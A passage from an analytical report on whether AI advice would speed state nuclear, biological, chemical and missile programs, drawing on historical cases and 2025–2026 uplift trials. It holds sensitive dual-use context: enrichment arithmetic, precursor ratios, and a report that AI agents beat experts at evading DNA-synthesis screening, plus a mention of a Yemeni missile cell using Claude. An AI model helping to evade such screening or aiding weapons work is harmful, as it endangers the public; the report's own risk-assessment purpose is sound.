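Pakistan's six years suggest that outside knowledge can slow a program down. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, builds on this case to argue that new technologies, including AI, will have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. His *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025) divides the spread of a technology into four stages. New users gain access to the technology (diffusion), put it into production or wide use (adoption), and alter their existing systems to accommodate it (integration). Other governments respond by trying to contain or reverse the spread (stabilization).

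Each stage can fail for different reasons. Export controls can block diffusion. Adoption requires tacit knowledge, a suitable industrial base and an organisation that can experiment and learn. Integration is hard because the parts of a weapons program depend on one another. Changing the enrichment method, for example, disrupts everything planned around it. Much of the public worry about AI concerns only diffusion, when a government obtains good technical answers.

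Montgomery tests the scheme on what should be an easy case for technology transfer. A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment consortium, and later sold equipment and designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery questions the usual account that he sped up proliferation in all of them. Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan stole it, Montgomery points out, and the plans were incomplete, inaccurate and gave no reasons for the designers' choices of materials and dimensions. Pakistan dropped its plans for a simpler machine in favour of Khan's, then had to change the rest of its enrichment plans to match.

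Khan's customers faced the same difficulties with even less industry to help overcome them. Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how." Iran recognised that its first centrifuge was a poor design but could not test a machine based on a new design until 2009. Because the customers all needed the same parts, Western intelligence could also trace their orders, and in 2003 the United States and its partners intercepted a shipment to Libya.

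North Korea did better, choosing a superior Pakistani design and probably making the parts itself by 2009. But its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Montgomery concludes that Khan's help did not significantly hasten that test. He judges the overall effect of Khan's network a success for nonproliferation.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The comparison of six years with two is between one country and an average of others, many of them richer. Pakistan might also have taken longer than average with a simple machine. Without Khan, Iran might have built a better centrifuge sooner, or it might never have begun. Iran also learned from its bad machines despite the slow start, and by 2025 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The evidence better supports Montgomery's narrower point that plans are of little use to an organisation that does not understand the reasons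 behind them.

Allison and Herzog respond directly to Montgomery, and they disagree with him mainly about how far the point applies to AI. They argue that AI differs from the hardware of earlier cases because it spreads and changes quickly and may transfer tacit knowledge automatically. They expect language models to help with decisions about enrichment, reactors and plutonium separation, as well as with bomb design. An AI agent can look for gaps in a stolen blueprint, recalculate the doubtful parts and propose a test. This weakens the analogy with earlier cases, because Pakistan lost time on these problems.

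Khan's plans did damage partly because leaders trusted the plans over a simpler proposal from their own engineers. Confident but mistaken advice from an AI could lead a weak program into a similar detour, and a program that lacks experts is the least able to notice the mistake.

### Iraq, Libya and management

Kemp accepts that managing the program is still hard. States "must know how to run a research and development program," he told MIT News, and he named Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries held back by their political and bureaucratic institutions. Others have made such institutional problems central to their explanation.

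In a 2012 article for Foreign Affairs, the political scientist Jacques Hymans counted seven countries that launched dedicated nuclear weapons programs before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded, and they had taken about 17 years. Information about nuclear weapons became steadily easier to find over this period, so a shortage of information is a poor explanation for the slowdown. In his book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans blames rulers who treat the state as their own property. They interfere in technical decisions, set impossible deadlines and reward loyalty above competence, and their scientists stop behaving like professionals.

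Later programs also faced new obstacles, such as inspections, export controls and, in Iraq's case, an air strike on a reactor in 1981. The countries that started late were generally poorer. Hymans's figures therefore show that something other than information was scarce, but they don't prove that it was good management.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016), a study of Iraq and Libya based on archives and interviews with participants, concludes that state capacity shaped the outcomes of both countries' nuclear weapons programs. Iraq came fairly close to a weapon before the 1991 Gulf War ended its program, while Libya never came near one. Libya had bought centrifuge components, but Muammar Gaddafi had hollowed out the institutions needed to turn them into a working plant. When Libya gave up the program in 2003, much of the equipment was still in crates.

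Neither of the usual explanations fits the Libyan case well. The government had money, suppliers and documents but lacked people and institutions able to use them. Montgomery adds that Libya may not have wanted a bomb very much, which more information would not have changed, and may have valued the program as something to bargain away.

Hymans describes Iraq's Saddam Hussein as a ruler who meddled too much, while Braut-Hegghammer puts more weight on how little control the leadership had over its scientists, whose work drifted for years without effective oversight. If she is right, Saddam could have used an AI system to compare laboratory reports with the schedule and find that progress had stalled. If Hymans is right, the same system would have given him another means of meddling. In either case, the system would have depended on honest reports, and scientists who fear punishment have good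 reason to falsify them.

Badly managed nuclear weapons programs can still succeed. Montgomery notes that personal dictatorships seek nuclear weapons more often than other governments and succeed less often, but North Korea is a personal dictatorship and has them. Pakistan built a bomb even though its uranium and plutonium teams harmed each other's work by competing and almost nobody supervised Khan. Organisation seems to have been the main constraint in Libya, and for some years in Iraq, but elsewhere it was one of several sources of delay.

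### Lost skill and the failures AI could repair

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, whose definition of tacit knowledge appeared earlier, took the idea further in a 1995 article in the American Journal of Sociology. They argued that if a generation of weapons designers retired without training successors, the world would partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. The documents would survive, but a later government would have to reinvent much of the work. They cited programs that found the bomb difficult to build despite having excellent information. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union did not test its first device until 1949, four years after the Americans. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain's first test came more than five years after its 1947 decision to build a bomb.

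Both countries also had to build reactors and wait for plutonium, so their delays cannot be attributed to missing skill alone. The United States provides a clearer example. When it set out to refurbish an ageing warhead in the 2000s, it could no longer make one of the warhead's materials, code-named Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Even after engineers recreated the process, the product did not behave properly. Los Alamos later explained that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential, which the original makers had not known.

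An AI system with every surviving document could not have looked up that fact, because nobody had written it down. It might have suggested impurities as a cause earlier and so reduced the number of experiments, but some experiments would still have been necessary. Fogbank also shows that a country with enough money and laboratories can recover lost skill.

Kemp's history of centrifuges counts against MacKenzie and Spinardi's uninvention argument, since country after country reinvented the machine in a couple of years. One likely reason is that a team can build a single centrifuge, watch it fail and try again at modest cost, which lets engineers make up for missing skill with practice. Bomb designers get much less feedback, because a full test consumes fissile material and other countries may detect it. The uninvention argument is therefore stronger for weapon design than for enrichment. AI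 agents also improve their work by testing and revising, so they would probably help most with the parts of enrichment that engineers can test cheaply. Many states have managed those parts without AI.

The table lists the failures in these cases and what a capable AI adviser might have done about them. The last column is a judgment based on the historical record, because no public experiment has tested it.

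| Failure | Where it occurred | What an AI adviser could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or inaccurate plans | Pakistan, Iran, Libya | A good deal: finding gaps and errors, and suggesting what to test |
| Choice of an overambitious design | Pakistan | Possibly years, if the leadership had listened |
| Weak manufacturing base | Pakistan, Iran, Libya | Something: training and fault-finding, but no machine tools or practised hands |
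| Dependence on foreign suppliers | Khan's customers | Little, until the state could make the parts itself |
| Rivalry and poor supervision | Pakistan, Iraq | Uncertain, and possibly harmful under an interfering ruler |
| Weak motivation | Libya | Almost nothing |
| Too little plant capacity | Any program seeking several weapons | Only what better operation and faster construction can add |

Pakistan gives a rough idea of how large the benefit could be. If an adviser had cut its design work from six years to the average of two, the country would have saved four years on that step, which is a long time in a regional arms race. This is an upper estimate because it assumes that Pakistan could have matched countries with stronger industries and that no other part of the program would have delayed the bomb.

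The cases in the same table where states failed because of poor organisation are less reassuring. Bad institutions held back Libya's program more reliably than secrecy did, and current AI systems are not a substitute for institutions. But a system of agents that can plan, divide up and check technical work performs some of the functions of a competent engineering organisation, and a ruler who distrusts his scientists might prefer it to them. To make up for missing workshops as well, such a system would need automated manufacturing, including 3D printing, and Montgomery doubts that this will be possible soon.

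### Iran and North Korea in 2026

Iran shows how much can depend on material a state has already made. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing its nuclear sites. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched to up to 60 per cent uranium-235. No other non-nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty has produced uranium enriched to that level.

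The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes 60 per cent as a short technical step from the weapons-grade level of 90 per cent. It also repeats a warning from Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, though he added that this did not mean Iran had one. His figure agrees with the agency's threshold, since the stock at 60 per cent contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. By the 5,000-unit rule, the stock represents roughly 50,000 units of separative work, or about ten years of work for Kemp's cafeteria-sized plant.

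Nobody outside Iran can say how much of the material at the country's bombed nuclear sites is still usable. Grossi told the IAEA board in June 2026 that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of this material, meaning inspectors could no longer trace it. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the attacks of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but inspectors have never seen a fourth, at Isfahan. Iran declared that plant the day before the bombing began. As of November 2026, the IAEA did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material.

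Bombing centrifuges removes future capacity but does not undo the separative work they have already done. If Iran can recover its few hundred kilograms of 60 per cent uranium, obtaining material for a first weapon will be much less of an obstacle than the damage to its plants suggests. Iran would still need some working enrichment capacity if it wanted weapons-grade uranium, and it would still have to turn the uranium into a weapon. But more of the remaining work would be design and engineering, where AI advice is more useful. If the stock is lost or out of reach, Iran would have to build plants again, and AI advice would be less useful.

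North Korea already has weapons and is spending heavily on the capacity to make more. Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) describes an IAEA report of 28 August 2026 that identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex, with room for up to 28 cascades (groups of connected centrifuges). The IAEA report also found signs that an annex at Kangson, near the capital, began operating in January. ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that Grossi said in November that the older Yongbyon plant was being extended again, and that workers had started the extension in mid-September and finished its exterior by late October.

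North Korea is also working on plutonium. In Daily Sabah's *North Korea expanding ability to build nuclear weapons*, Grossi reports a rapid increase in operations at the Yongbyon reactor and more activity at the plant that separates plutonium from the reactor's fuel. He cites an estimate that the country has a few dozen warheads.

North Korea has already tested nuclear weapons six times and is evidently still spending heavily on producing more material, which is consistent with the idea that material limits the size of its arsenal. The evidence is lopsided, however, because the IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009 and relies on satellite images and published photographs, which show buildings but almost nothing about the work of designers. The Kangson annex gives some sense of the physical delay. North Korea built it in 2024, and the first signs of operation came in January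 2026, at least a year later. An extension's walls can go up in six weeks, but a plant adds nothing to an arsenal until someone has made, installed and started the machines inside.

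## Handling pathogens, obtaining precursors and producing agents at scale

Material is a much smaller obstacle to a biological weapon than to a nuclear one, because pathogens reproduce. A program with a small sample can grow as much of the pathogen as its equipment allows, and biology has no equivalent of the 5,000 separative work units needed to enrich the uranium for each bomb. Chemical weapons fall in between, since their precursors are mostly industrial chemicals with civilian uses, but an army needs thousands of tons of them.

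### Why biological material is easier for a state to get

Many pathogens occur in nature, and hospitals, vaccine makers and research institutes keep others for legitimate reasons. Most of the equipment is dual-use, with both civilian and military purposes. Rules on laboratory safety and on who may hold dangerous organisms restrict private individuals, but a government writes those rules and can license its own laboratories.

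International law is also weaker here than in the nuclear field. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons but has no system of inspection, according to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq’s proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNMOVIC, the second of two UN commissions that inspected Iraq. Britain's draft of the treaty would also have banned research and provided for on-site checks, but the United States and the Soviet Union dropped both provisions when they negotiated the final text (Leitenberg, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014). A state can therefore study dangerous pathogens openly, as defence, and no equivalent of the IAEA counts what it holds.

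The supply of material M in the formula for complementary inputs is therefore plentiful, and output depends mainly on the other inputs. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons, bases her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) on the contrast between fissile material, which is hard to get but behaves predictably once a state has it, and living organisms, which are easy to get but evolve, die, or lose the properties that made them useful. She argues that the hard part is keeping an organism usable from the laboratory to the target, which takes skilled people who have worked together for years.

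### The record of the biological programs

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan between 2008 and 2012. She concluded that no program had fully succeeded and that the programs achieved much less than their spending would suggest. The table gives her figures for four states. The sums come from different decades, so they are only roughly comparable.

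| Program | Duration and cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years, an estimated $35 billion | Bombs with several natural agents; work on engineered ones stayed exploratory |
| United States | 27 years, about $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs with about half a dozen agents |
| Iraq | About 20 years, over $80 million in the last five | Bombs that would have destroyed most of their contents |
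| South Africa | 12 years, over $30 million | Poisons for assassination |

The Soviet program was by far the largest. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, puts its staff at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support workers. In his testimony to Congress, Leitenberg described 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight standby plants could together have started making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order.

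A program of that size had enough material and equipment. From 1972 it mainly aimed to use new molecular genetics techniques to create pathogens that would defeat an enemy's medicines, vaccines and detectors. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them, but its stockpiles still consisted of genetically unmodified strains. Its delivery systems could reach Europe, China and Alaska, but not the rest of the United States. Leitenberg found no evidence of the biological warhead for intercontinental missiles that others had reported.

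Whether the Soviet program failed depends on the standard used. It did not produce the new generation of weapons that its leaders ordered in the early 1970s, but it could make thousands of tons of agent a year, which gave the country a real weapon against its neighbours. In 1979 an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores and killed at least 66 people in the city, which is evidence both that safety was poor and that the agent worked.

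Most of the failures that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes involve skill or organisation. Each increase in production volume brings new problems and forces staff to change the process, and contamination delayed both the American and the Soviet programs. Commercial drug makers have the same trouble. Skills fade without practice, and experience with one organism transfers badly to the next, so a team that switches to another agent has to relearn much of its work.

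Secrecy made all this worse. The Soviet authorities limited contact between institutes so that no one would know too much, which cut off the people who had to produce an agent from the people who had developed it. Zilinskas writes, in a paper for CSWMD, a research centre at the US National Defense University, that scientists at Biopreparat, the nominally civilian arm of the program, learned about some of the program's plans from military colleagues who let things slip while working or relaxing with them. In both the Soviet and Iraqi programs, staff reported false results because failure was harshly punished.

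NCEEER's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan, found that developing a militarily useful weapon is "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure", because it depends on skills that the people doing the work built up through experience.

Iraq's biological weapons program was small, with about a hundred people. It could grow agents using supplies imported in bulk, and those imports later helped UN inspectors expose the program. It was much worse at dissemination, which means spreading an agent over a target in a form that still causes disease. Its bombs would have killed most of the organisms they carried, an engineering failure that more material would not have fixed.

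This history may be incomplete and out of date. The Arms Control Association's review of *Barriers to Bioweapons* notes that most of what outsiders know about these programs emerged after 1991, and that they knew very little before the first Soviet scientist defected in 1989. A program that succeeded and stayed secret would be missing from the record. The Soviet work on engineered pathogens also ended just as genetic engineering was becoming routine. Tasks that good scientists failed at in 1985 may be ordinary now, so that failure is weak evidence about a program starting today. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects new technology to help less than people think, because machines still need users who can adapt them and notice when they go wrong. The example of DNA copying, where manufacturers did build the skill into a machine, is evidence against her view.

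An AI adviser could have helped with some of these failures. It could have suggested causes of contamination. If the security services had given it access to both institutes, it could also have passed lessons between them without their scientists meeting. Sharing lessons this way would have partly remedied the worst effect of Soviet secrecy. The adviser could not have helped much where staff were inventing their data.

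### Laboratory trials with and without AI

Biology is the one part of this subject where researchers have run controlled experiments. The research organisation Active Site ran the largest in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks. Together the tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading language models without their safety filters (77 people). They received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but no instruction in laboratory work. The staff who judged the samples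 did not know which group had produced them.

AI made no measurable difference to the main result. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at keeping cells alive in culture, against 55.3 per cent in the internet group, a gap that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, the AI group had a higher success rate. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

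That range is wide because so few participants finished any difficult task. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the rates that occurred, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore rules out a very large effect for those models and users, but not a useful one. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the study with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. On that view, a large gain in lab performance would lead to a smaller increase in harm.

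A later review of the records suggests that the obstacle was something other than tacit knowledge, though many readers had taken the result as proof that it was tacit knowledge. Those readers had some support from the participants, since both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, above any single AI model. In the review, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by the biosecurity group SecureBio with the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went through the AI group's transcripts and notebooks for one task, assembling pieces of DNA. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method, which is pure analysis.

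The original study counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of them had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41 per cent) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice. If all 60 had started with a sound plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better with their hands. Still, bad advice caused much of what looked like clumsiness, and the 2026 models the team tested no longer made several of the same mistakes.

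Most other trials have been much smaller or have involved no laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares them (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The table lists the main trials that had a control group.

| Year | Participants | Setting | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 teams | Planning an attack on paper | None significant |
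| 2024 | 30 experts | Questions on several weapon types (Anthropic) | None significant |
| 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory (Anthropic) | No evidence of any |
| 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory | Trend in favour of AI; too few people to be sure |
| 2026 | 57 novices | Computer-based biology problems | 4.16 times more accurate |
| 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory (Active Site) | None significant on the main measure; modest gains on the way |

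The gap between the last two rows is the most informative result in the table. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, takes it as a sign that AI helps far more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is probably right, although the two studies differed in many ways besides the setting. Answering a question takes minutes and requires one correct reply, while the Active Site tasks took weeks and required a long chain of correct steps. Any gain on a single step can be lost if a later one fails.

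There is little evidence on newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American developer Reflection, describes a small trial that compared Beam with Kimi K3 as an aid to novices planning how to reconstruct a virus. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models. As of late 2026, the best public evidence about AI's help with laboratory work concerns models that are more than a year old, and the advice models give has visibly improved since.

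### From novices to state scientists

The trials tested undergraduates with no laboratory experience, whereas a state weapons program would employ trained staff. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about states, and they could overestimate or underestimate how much AI would help them.

Trained users may well gain more than novices. They ask more precise questions and are more likely to notice wrong answers, whereas the Active Site participants failed because they missed them. The review of AI and biosecurity adds that experts can use AI to move into a neighbouring field, which would matter to a program that has good vaccine scientists but nobody who knows how to build a munition. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, AI raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 among 50 biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 among 50 students, although neither gain was statistically significant.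 In Anthropic's 2026 tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise with the model and 0.37 with only the internet. None of their plans was fully workable.

A state can also use AI in ways the trial did not allow. It could give staff years instead of eight weeks of half-days, let them work in teams, and assign several teams to the same problem. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which are routine jobs for a government.

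The effect on states may be smaller. The trial's clearest gain was in cell culture, a skill that a government can hire. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, another SecureBio analysis, rank laboratory skills by how long they take to acquire. Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Adjusting a process to a new scale or a new organism takes months to years, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They argue that inexperience is a poor defence against an individual who needs only the basic skills. The slower skills matter more for a state, because the Soviet and Iraqi programs spent their time on work that required them.

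A military weapon also has to keep in storage and perform predictably when commanders order its use, requirements that a terrorist can ignore. No public trial has examined whether AI helps with either. Models also have less public writing on these subjects to learn from, though a government that has old records of its own could supply them.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests something closer to what experienced scientists do. The researchers took 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics laboratories, gave AI agents everything the scientists had known at the time, and asked what experiment to run next. They scored each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the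 right next one, although a one-sentence hint was often enough to correct them.

The score may understate what the AI agents could do, because the laboratory's choice was not necessarily the best one and each agent had only one try at each task. The effect of the hints matters more for state programs. An experienced scientist can often supply the missing sentence that a novice cannot, so a scientist and an AI agent might do better together than either would alone. No published laboratory trial with experienced scientists seems to have tested this.

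Amodei's view that the scarce inputs in biology are expertise and skill fits the history of state programs fairly well. Failure is also less of a setback than in a nuclear program. A failed batch wastes days or weeks and very little material, so a team can quickly try an AI agent's suggestion and report back. The main exception is dissemination, because neither models nor laboratory work can fully replace open-air trials, which take time and space and are hard to hide. The Soviet Union needed an island to test its weapons.

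### Tonnage, precursors and storage in Iraq and Syria

Quantity is again a constraint for chemical weapons. Iraq used about 3,000 tons of agent in its war with Iran, in some 101,000 munitions. Each munition therefore held roughly 30 kilograms on average, slightly more than the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in a significant quantity. A state that wants to use chemical weapons on a battlefield needs industrial-scale production and a steady supply of precursors.

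Iraq imported most of its precursors. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, cites a UN report of April 1994 in which Iraq's declared production was 4,340.5 tons of agent and its traceable precursor imports were 17,657 tons, or about four tons imported for each ton of agent. Some of the difference was unused stock, since UN inspectors oversaw the destruction of about 4,000 tons of precursors. The rest reflects waste and the chemistry itself. Better advice on running the plants could have reduced the waste, but it could not have made a reaction yield more product than its ingredients contain, which is a physical limit like the composition of natural uranium.

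Importing on this scale was not especially difficult in the early 1980s, when, according to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, no international agreements controlled trade in dual-use equipment and materials. Iraq used a state pesticide company as a front, which gave it a plausible reason to buy chemicals and equipment. As governments became more suspicious, Iraq stopped buying directly and turned to middlemen. It also began building plants to make its own precursors but still depended on foreign suppliers when the 1991 Gulf War ended production.

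A lack of knowledge also held Iraq back, at least at first. Two efforts to develop chemical weapons, from 1970 to 1974 and from 1974 to 1978, failed before a third succeeded. Iraqi chemists started from published sources and had to work out in the laboratory what those sources left out, including how to increase production. A capable AI adviser might have shortened that stage. It would have been less useful once the plants were running and production was limited by shipments of precursors.

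Storage was a problem for Iraq throughout the war. Many agents and precursors corrode ordinary steel, so a plant needs resistant vessels, pumps and pipes, and filled munitions can leak. Impure agent also breaks down sooner. Iraq could not make agents of good enough quality to keep as a reserve, so its main production complex filled munitions to order instead of building up a stock. After the war the program turned to agents that would last longer. Better chemical knowledge has clear military value for this engineering limit, because a country whose agent keeps for years can fight from its stockpile even if its plants are destroyed or its suppliers stop delivering.

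Plants and stocks of this size are also easy to destroy once inspectors have access. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Chemical Weapons Program Profile* reports that by the end of 1998 UN inspectors had overseen the destruction or disabling of more than 88,000 munitions, over 600 tons of agent and some 980 pieces of key production equipment. In its review of lessons from Iraq, UNMOVIC judged the system for monitoring the country's dual-use imports "very successful" and concluded that monitoring gave assurance that chemical weapons production had ended in 1991. Iraq still had its chemists and their knowledge, but it lacked equipment, chemicals and a way to buy more undetected.

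Syria's program was similarly limited. The country relied on foreign suppliers for important precursors and built up its stock over decades. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Most of this was precursors, which the military kept separate until it was preparing to use them. This made storage easier but did not remove the need for imports. An international operation shipped the last of the declared chemicals out of the country in June 2014.

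But Syrian forces continued to carry out chemical attacks. They dropped chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, and UN-backed investigators held the government responsible for another sarin attack in 2017, at Khan Shaykhun. Limits on tonnage and supply therefore constrain a government that wants to fight an army much more than one that wants to terrorise a town. Neither the chlorine nor the sarin attacks depended on a new discovery, and better advice would have made little difference to the government's ability to carry out the sarin attacks.

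### Control lists and new toxic molecules

Two arrangements now restrict what Iraq could once buy freely. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its three schedules list agents and precursors, and member states must declare specified activities with these chemicals and accept inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The Australia Group is an informal association of more than 40 governments, founded in 1985 in response to Iraq's use of chemical weapons. Its members require export licences for listed precursors, production equipment such as corrosion-resistant vessels, and a range of pathogens and biological equipment. China and Russia are not members, though both have their own export controls.

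Lists of controlled chemicals cannot include a chemical that nobody has thought of. In 2022, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a short paper by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, raised this as a concern about AI. It described an experiment at a small American company that used machine learning to look for medicines. The company's software normally steered away from toxic molecules, but for a conference on threats from new technology, the researchers had it look for them instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including known nerve agents and many molecules that no one had described before.

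The experiment predates today's AI agents, and software has become much more capable since, but it still illustrates how far design can get ahead of the other steps. The researchers did not make or test any of the molecules. The predicted toxicities may be wrong, and the researchers did not establish which of the 40,000 molecules anyone could make in quantity, from what precursors, or whether the product would survive storage and use. Answering these questions for one candidate would take a laboratory far longer than six hours. Design had never taken much of the total time, so by Amdahl's law, speeding it up saves little overall.

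The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon, whether or not its schedules list it, so identifying more possible agents does not create a gap in the law. Syria's use of chlorine, for example, violated the convention even though chlorine is on none of the schedules. Enforcement is more vulnerable to new agents. Customs officers, export licensing staff and inspectors mostly work from lists, because a chemical's name is easier to check than its intended use.

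States found gaps in the lists of controlled chemicals long before AI. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok family of nerve agents, which the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not name when it came into force. Its members added these agents only in 2019, more than two decades later and a year after attackers had used one in the English city of Salisbury. Lists can therefore fall behind even when new agents appear one family at a time. But developing the Novichok agents took a large state program with its own chemists, plants and test sites.

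How much AI weakens control lists depends on how many new designs a program can produce. If testing and production stay slow, it can pursue only a handful, however many the software generates. Automated laboratories could raise that number. Regulators can respond to some extent by listing whole families of related chemicals, and many governments also have "catch-all" rules that require a licence for any export they suspect is meant for a weapon. New designs weaken equipment controls less, because a plant needs much the same vessels and pumps whichever corrosive chemical it makes.

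Biology has a comparable problem. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, but the review of AI and biosecurity reports that AI agents beat the median human expert on a test of evading such screening. This is a concern for a safeguard aimed at private customers. It matters less for governments, which can make DNA in their own laboratories and which supplier checks were never likely to stop.

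States also have a reason to prefer old agents to new ones. An army needs to know how a weapon behaves in heat, in storage and after months in a shell. Earlier programs spent years learning this about the classic agents, and no one has done that work for a newly designed molecule. A government that wanted a dependable arsenal soon would probably choose an agent already on the control lists, and would then need the precursors those lists cover.

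## Building and testing missiles

A state needs a reliable way to deliver any weapon it makes. A nuclear bomb deters an enemy only if it can reach them, and unreliable missiles force a state to build spares. If each missile has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n missiles arrives is 1 − (1 − p)^n. To be 95 per cent sure of hitting one target, a state needs five missiles when p is 0.5 but only two when p is 0.85. Better missiles would therefore save it three nuclear warheads per target, which partly makes up for a shortage of fissile material. The calculation ignores missile defences. It also overstates the chance of success for new designs, because a shared flaw can make every missile of a type fail in the same way.

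Long-range ballistic missiles are hard to build. Their engines have to withstand extreme heat and pressure. The guidance system has to steer accurately during the few minutes of powered flight, after which the missile mostly coasts. The warhead then re-enters the atmosphere so fast that it would be destroyed without protection. A nuclear warhead also has to be light enough for the missile to lift and sturdy enough to survive the flight. Guidance is partly a software problem, and the missile cell in Yemen used Claude for software. Engines and re-entry depend more on materials, manufacturing and physical trials.

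### Test records in North Korea and Iran

North Korea began by copying Soviet Scud missiles obtained from Egypt, and first launched one in 1984. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *North Korea Missile Launch Activity* (2023, updated to January 2026) counts more than 300 launches. The table combines its figures with two narrower records. The last column shows the average number of launches per success.

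| Record | Years | Launches | Failure rate | Launches per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea under Kim Il Sung | 1984–1994 | 17 | About 50% | 2.0 |
| North Korea under Kim Jong Il | 1994–2011 | 44 | About 23% | 1.3 |
| North Korea under Kim Jong Un | 2011–2023 | More than 272 (to 2025) | About 15% | 1.2 |
| Scuds and Nodongs only, under Kim Jong Un | 2011–2017 | 33 | 6% | 1.1 |
| Iranian space rockets | 2008–2025 | 22 | 59% | 2.4 |

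Other datasets give different totals. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) leaves out any missile that cannot carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, according to NTI's *The CNS North Korea Missile Test Database*. By that standard, North Korea launched only 16 missiles under Kim Jong Il. *76% Success Rate North Missile... Where Did It Get the Technology From?*, a newspaper report by Yang, cites the same dataset's total of 204 missiles up to October 2022, of which 156 succeeded.

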